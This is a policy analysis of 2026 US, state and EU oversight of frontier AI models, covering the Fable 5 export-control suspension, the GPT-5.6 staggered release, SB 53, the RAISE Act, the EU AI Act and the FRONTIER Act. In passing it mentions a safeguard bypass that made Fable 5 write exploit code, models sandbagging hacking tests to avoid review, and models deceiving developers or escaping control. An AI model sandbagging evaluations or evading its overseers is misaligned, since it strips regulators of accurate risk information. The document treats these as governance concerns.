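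The order does little about models that stay inside a company. The 30-day period never starts for a model that the company doesn't plan to release, although the company could still ask for an assessment. The order also wouldn't cover a model that greatly accelerated AI research but was mediocre at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding, so agencies have to pay for the work from their existing budgets.

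President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president call on private industry for national defence, to require reports from developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. The government could therefore have learned of a model while the company was still training it. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. His own order has no equivalent duty, and the Congressional Research Service sees it as part of a continuing shift from the safety of AI systems towards protecting them from outside attack.

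Under the final clause of section 3 of Trump's order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause does not ban licensing, because section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws against Anthropic.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

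On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had set up for Claude Mythos Preview.

At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Another law firm's alert, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the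 first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

#### The evidence

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

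Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company ran its own tests of the same tasks, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

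Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the part of the Commerce Department responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and credited CAISI, the government's testing centre, with this kind of assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts could both be true, since even very strong safeguards might be inadequate for a very dangerous model, but outsiders can't tell without the government's evaluation.

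Giving American officials early access to Fable 5 did not prevent the dispute. They had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the government acted only afterwards, when it learned of Amazon's report. A company that shows officials its model in advance may therefore get little assurance that they won't object later.

#### The legal authority

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular export. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that such letters don't need their formal approval. This one had no interagency review. The letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

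An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, explains why the letter's legal basis is doubtful. The letter covered foreign nationals from every country, but the regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But both the law and the regulations concern exports, and it isn't clear that using a chatbot involves one.

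Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But this requires releasing the technology itself, and people who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The order had a stronger legal basis for any foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

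Commerce could reply that distillation lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities from its answers, as Anthropic itself has often warned. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but giving the finished program to a foreign national in the United States still doesn't count as an export under these rules. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

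On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether they were lawful.

#### The settlement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, when he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

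Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give designated officials expanded early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to let them test the safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help.

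The government therefore ended the dispute with a promise that it would learn about Anthropic's models earlier. But Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments in Lutnick's letter remain undisclosed. Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It gave no criteria for doing so and did not promise a hearing or an appeal.

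### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while its rival's models were offline. On 24 June Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of conversations with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office. Stan calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

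OpenAI publicly described a milder arrangement, in which it had told the government which partners were taking part. It announced the limited preview on 26 June but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

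The Commerce Department then cleared the model for general release, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026). OpenAI released it on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the preview. Those 13 days may have given large software companies time to repair some flaws, but the hospitals in the earlier example needed four months.

Trump's order didn't require OpenAI to agree. The framework didn't exist yet, and the order describes officials and companies choosing partners together, whereas Altman described officials approving each customer. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models offline, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate.

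### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which led the effort, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

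Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, tried to get the document through the courts. It had made a freedom-of-information request in August, and on 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices that had dealt with OpenAI. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wanted information about the framework, the government's legal authority for it and the companies taking part.

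The lawsuit quickly produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer expected to agree soon on a timetable for further documents. Conner reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and it is unclear whether the government has released it since.

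#### Possible reasons for secrecy

The administration does not seem to have explained publicly why it withheld the framework. Some secrecy would be easy to defend. If developers knew the questions in the hacking tests, they could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. Attackers could also use details of the tests to learn which weaknesses to look for. And companies would share less about their unreleased models if they expected competitors to see that information.

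These reasons don't apply to most of the procedure. The government could say which kinds of model it reviews, how long a review lasts, how it chooses trusted partners and how a company can challenge a decision, without revealing any test questions. The exact threshold is a harder case, because a developer could try to keep a model just below it. But large companies would probably learn roughly where it was as officials assessed more of their models, while smaller ones wouldn't.

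Secrecy also makes the framework harder to improve. Researchers can't point out that a test period is too short, or that a dangerous kind of model is exempt, if they don't know the rules. Kantrowitz's worry about secret projects applies here, since officials would hear about their mistakes mainly from companies that might benefit from those mistakes.

### The dispute over British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working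 with the government to expand access.

A senior official gave two reasons. The United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason has some merit, because a model that can find flaws in American networks is a risk to them whoever uses it. But the British institute is an experienced tester in an allied country, and the computer systems at risk are often the same in both countries. If its testers find a flaw in a widely used program, fixing it protects Americans too.

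The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, so the policy can't always have kept British testers out until after release. It may have meant only that the Americans started first.

The order of testing affects how much the British government can learn before release. If American officials used their full 30 days and the British then needed three weeks, a company would wait 51 days to release a model that both had tested. A company in a hurry would probably release it sooner and let the British finish afterwards. Britain would then lose its early warning, and the company and the American government would lose a second opinion before release.

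The British government has little power to prevent this because the institute's access is voluntary. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it didn't have Mythos 5.1. Tiered disclosure can therefore leave an ally uninformed even when the company is willing to share.

### Whether the framework works as licensing

A company that ignores the framework and releases a covered model breaks no rule in the order. The framework is therefore not a licensing system, which would make it illegal to release the model without permission. Conner nevertheless calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and Spencer Fane argues that the suspension of Fable 5 made the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

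The best evidence for this is Kessler's answer at the July hearing, when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's path. Kessler had used one of those tools a few weeks earlier, so the answer described something close to a requirement.

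The threat has limits. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, so a company that could check nationality could keep serving its American customers. The legal doubts about the Fable letter would also give a company a reasonable chance in court. But a lawsuit could take months, and Anthropic would have had two major products offline in the meantime. A company with customers around the world would likely lose less money by complying than by going to court, even if it won.

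Where the system works as licensing, it lacks some of the usual protections. Licence applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The framework's criteria are secret, and the order states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules for frontier models, but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

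Secret criteria also make it hard to rule out favouritism. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models when it received the letter. The letter could have been a punishment, but it could also have been a response to Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model. Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether Commerce was treating Anthropic as it would treat any other company.

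#### Whether it favours large companies

According to Stan, the coalition's letter argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, which had already seen the framework. A small developer that hasn't seen the rules can't plan a release around them, and might struggle to survive a month's delay that would barely affect Google. Companies chosen as trusted partners can also use and prepare for a powerful model before their competitors. When Commerce relaxed its order in June, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 included major American firms.

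Large companies, however, have borne most of the visible burden so far. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days before the controls ended, and OpenAI had to limit its launch. Few small companies could afford to train a model that reached the threshold.

The framework may also exempt many of the developers who were left out. Allen describes it as covering models whose developers don't release their code publicly. If that is right, an open-source developer could release a model without any review, and might gain an advantage over the large companies. Such an exemption would be odd from a security standpoint, since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The order doesn't mention one, so the coalition's claim is hard to judge without the framework's text. But the secrecy gives an advantage to the companies that have seen the rules, even if the rules are fair.

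### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, after a meeting with Trump, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The commitment followed incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Unlike the June order, it deals with how companies supervise their own models.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the four commitments. The companies promised controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems. They agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board committee review internal progress reports.

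The promise about staff addresses a weakness. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. An oversight team helps only if executives have to listen to it, and the commitment leaves each company to arrange this for itself.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Neither he nor the companies announced any way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start.

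#### The December deadlines

The commitment had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which suggests that the administration sees frontier AI largely as a security matter. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it owns.

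| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is complying |

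A company could easily take these steps without changing much. It could meet the first two deadlines by naming a team and signing a contract, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. It would also write its own minimum standards. The board meeting is only something the companies "will aim" to hold, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

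Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so the deadlines may add little there. The deadlines could make more difference at a company that has disclosed less, such as xAI. How much governments benefit would still depend on who reads the auditor's findings. According to Duball's summary, the progress reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

The same White House statement gives an example of what the public learns from these meetings. It says the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment is reassuring if correct, but outsiders see little of the evidence behind it, as with METR's redacted study of Anthropic.

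### What the government can enforce

Most of these arrangements have no legal penalty of their own. The table lists what could happen to a company that refused to cooperate.

| Arrangement | What the company should do | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Give officials up to 30 days' access to a covered model | None in the order |
| "Is informed" letter | Get a licence before letting foreigners use a model | Possible criminal penalties, unless a court rejects the letter |
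| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | Address security risks, cooperate on releases and report malicious activity | Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement |
| Requests about GPT-5.6 and British testing | Delay or limit access | None stated |
| Joint Commitment and its deadlines | Hire an auditor and set internal controls | None stated |

Only the letter is clearly binding, and it restricts access to a model without requiring the company to disclose anything. Officials can still use it as leverage to get information, as they did with Anthropic. A president could presumably restore the 2023 reporting duties by issuing a new order under the Defense Production Act.

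Export controls work best on models with many foreign users. If a company kept a model for its own research and let only American staff use it, Commerce would have no export to control, and no rule in the table would require the company to tell the government that the model existed.

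## Rules set by legislatures in the United States and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to tell state officials about dangers from models that only their own staff can use. No federal rule requires this. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Congress has considered bills that would go further than SB 53 but has passed none of them.

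### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

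SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, because California can fine a company that breaks its own framework. But the company still writes the promises, and it can weaken them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which means making the model available to a third party. Letting an outsider use the model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which went only to selected American organisations, would therefore need a report, but a company could let government testers examine a model for months without publishing a report.

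Companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't appoint anyone to check whether a redaction was justified.

#### Summaries of risk from internal use

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

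The law doesn't specify what a summary should contain. A frank company could use it to tell officials that an unreleased model exists, what staff use it for and why the company considers that safe. But a company could probably also comply by stating in a single page that it had assessed its internal models and found the risk low. It wouldn't have to give test scores, the share of computing power that AI agents use or the share of code changes that people review.

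The definition of catastrophic risk further limits what the summaries must cover. A summary would have to include a model's doubling of the speed of AI research only if the company had assessed whether that speedup could lead to mass casualties or enormous damage. A summary could also leave out the company's doubts, as the public version of Anthropic's August risk report did. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover an honest best guess.

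The emergency office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public records requests. The law expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The anonymised annual reports that begin in 2027 don't have to cover them either. A warning about an unreleased model might therefore reach only a few emergency planners.

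### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with legislators, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. For example, they define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

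New York will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It will also have a more conventional regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will administer the act and keep a current record of who owns each large developer. Unlike California's emergency office, the department has broad power to make rules, so it could eventually specify what makes a report useful.

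The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. SB 53 has a similar provision. If Congress or an agency set an equally strict standard, a company could follow it instead of reporting the same incident under several sets of rules.

### The EU AI Act and its code

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which could happen before training ends.

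Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by following the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the European market, although it can sometimes send an interim version first. The report describes how the company built the model, what the model can do and how people use it. It explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators and test results with samples of the model's answers.

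A model report is much more demanding than anything SB 53 requires. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It also normally receives an update at least every six months for the company's most capable models. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

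| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California | Developers on the EU market, with the strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | Framework and transparency reports | Similar to California | Training-data summary, and safety summaries if needed |
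| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Incident reports | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | In the framework and regular summaries | In the framework | Mostly in reports on models that are also on the market |
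| Redactions | Trade secrets, security, public safety and legal duties | Similar to California | Sensitive details in public versions, but almost none in reports to officials |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

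A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Models that never go on sale

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for the model because OpenAI hasn't deployed it. If staff were using the model, OpenAI would have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use in its next summary to the emergency office, and officials would have to rely on the company to be frank.

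The AI Office wouldn't get a model report, because OpenAI hadn't put the model on the European market. A recital to the AI Act also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. A model that wrote most of the code for a commercial product might not qualify for this exclusion, but a company would probably argue that the model was only a research tool.

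The code gives European officials some indirect evidence about unreleased models. A company has to estimate in its framework when its models will reach the next level of systemic risk, so the AI Office could see that the company expected a more dangerous model within months. The report on a public model also has to cover any use of that model to develop or supervise others, so officials could learn that it was helping to build its successor, but not what the successor could do.

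The main weakness of all three laws as an early warning is that they require the most detail when a company releases a model. A company that decides a model is too dangerous to release therefore has to publish less about it than about a safer model that it releases.

### Which incidents companies must report

The deadlines look strict when applied to OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. Counting from that date, a 15-day deadline would have required a report two weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have required one 26 days before the email.

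However, SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report of the Medicare breach. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other damage counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which normally means at least a billion dollars in damage. An incident that causes no harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The published account of the breach doesn't describe anything like that.

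The same definition leaves out most thefts of model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report it. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach that a company should report within five days.

Even if SB 53 had required a report, the report might have gone to the wrong people. OpenAI would have told an emergency office in California about a weakness in an Australian website. The office could pass the report to the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.

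### Filings and enforcement so far

Nobody outside the Californian government can yet tell how well the reporting works. The emergency office's first annual report on incidents and the Attorney General's first report on whistleblowers are both due on 1 January 2027. Both will contain aggregated, anonymised information.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and no public enforcement action seems to have followed. The group could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework, but the dispute also shows how ambiguous wording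 protects the company that wrote it.

The European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The model reports the Commission receives are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge their quality.

Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The Illinois legislature went further in SB 315, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits.

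### Whistleblowers

Officials may have no way to learn that a summary is misleading unless an employee tells them. SB 53 therefore bans developers from punishing certain employees who report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. An employee who knew that a company had left an alarming assessment out of its summary could report the omission without first proving that anyone was in danger.

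The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. If the employee shows that the report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who complained monthly, and inform senior executives and directors every quarter, though executives don't receive complaints about themselves.

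The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies to reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate, but not to journalists or the public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, had been a researcher in pretraining, the first stage of building a model. It isn't clear that the protection would cover someone in that job, and this part of the law wouldn't protect a public post anyway. An older Californian law protects employees in general who report illegal conduct to officials, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

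European protection is broader in some ways. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and former employees, and it protects public disclosure in some circumstances. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of the gaps in American law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the House has a matching bill. It would protect employees and contractors who warn about dangers to public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law, and those who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. A worker could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to court if the department took too long. Congress has not passed the bill, which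 will otherwise expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027.

### Federal bills on frontier AI

#### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would turn much of California's approach into national law, with several improvements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the bill's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm. Large developers would also have to hire licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, and show them unredacted material. The government could order extra audits after an incident.

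The draft would let state attorneys general opt in to receive all the confidential information, so that one federal agency wouldn't be alone in knowing about a dangerous model. It would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which would run the system and currently gets $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. Congress would have to provide the money separately.

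Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes three levels of duty.

| Level | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Framework, yearly audit and reports on risk, including from internal use |
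| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill counts a loss of control or a theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Medicare breach might have qualified. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

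These powers are stronger than those the administration used against Claude Fable 5, because they extend to models kept inside the company. They also have more safeguards: the secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, justify it at a hearing and send it to Congress, and the company could challenge it in court. The bill would bar any other federal official from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which might rule out some letters like the one Anthropic received.

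OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That would be a serious omission, because the system still depends heavily on companies' own accounts of their internal models.

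By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require transparency, incident reporting and audits, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

#### The bill blocked in the Senate

Senators from both parties were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Their draft included a duty of care for AI companies and would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the midterm elections.

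On 29 September, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made government review of advanced models mandatory. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The result doesn't show how many senators would have supported the bill, because there was no vote. On the same day, the heads of six AI companies agreed to the voluntary Joint Commitment at the White House.

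Warner's bill, like every other pending bill, will expire in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the next Congress to want stricter rules but points out that they would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a strict bill would need many Republican votes or Trump's agreement.

### Attempts to override state laws

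Most federal proposals have come with an attempt to stop states from making their own rules. Supporters of this approach, called preemption, argue that companies shouldn't have to follow a different law in every state. The burden on companies is modest for now because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, but it could grow if more states pass laws and their definitions diverge.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court to block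 the law. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

For three years, the Great American AI Act would block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. It would not block state laws on how people use AI after release. The two kinds of law are hard to separate, because a law on chatbots, for example, may require a company to change how it trains them.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law it targets. However, the word "new" leaves some doubt about what would happen to duties already in force. The bill's summary gives no end date for the restriction.

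Replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act would have some advantages. A company that withheld a report for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million under the Act, at a maximum of $1 million a day, but only $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation. The Act would also provide licensed verifiers and a federal agency to receive reports on internal use. But employees could lose California's anonymous reporting channels, and states couldn't adopt stricter rules if a later administration enforced the federal ones weakly.

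Critics mostly want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. In a letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition asked senators for such a minimum and for mandatory independent audits. LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the Great American AI Act the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought it shouldn't pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

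### Challenges to compelled disclosure

A company could also challenge these laws in court as compelled speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. The Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985) gives the government more freedom to require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products or services. A model's release date would easily qualify, but an assessment of whether the model might contribute to a catastrophe is closer to an opinion.

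In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children, even though the reports would go to the state in confidence. A developer could use that reasoning against SB 53's summaries of internal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court found that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

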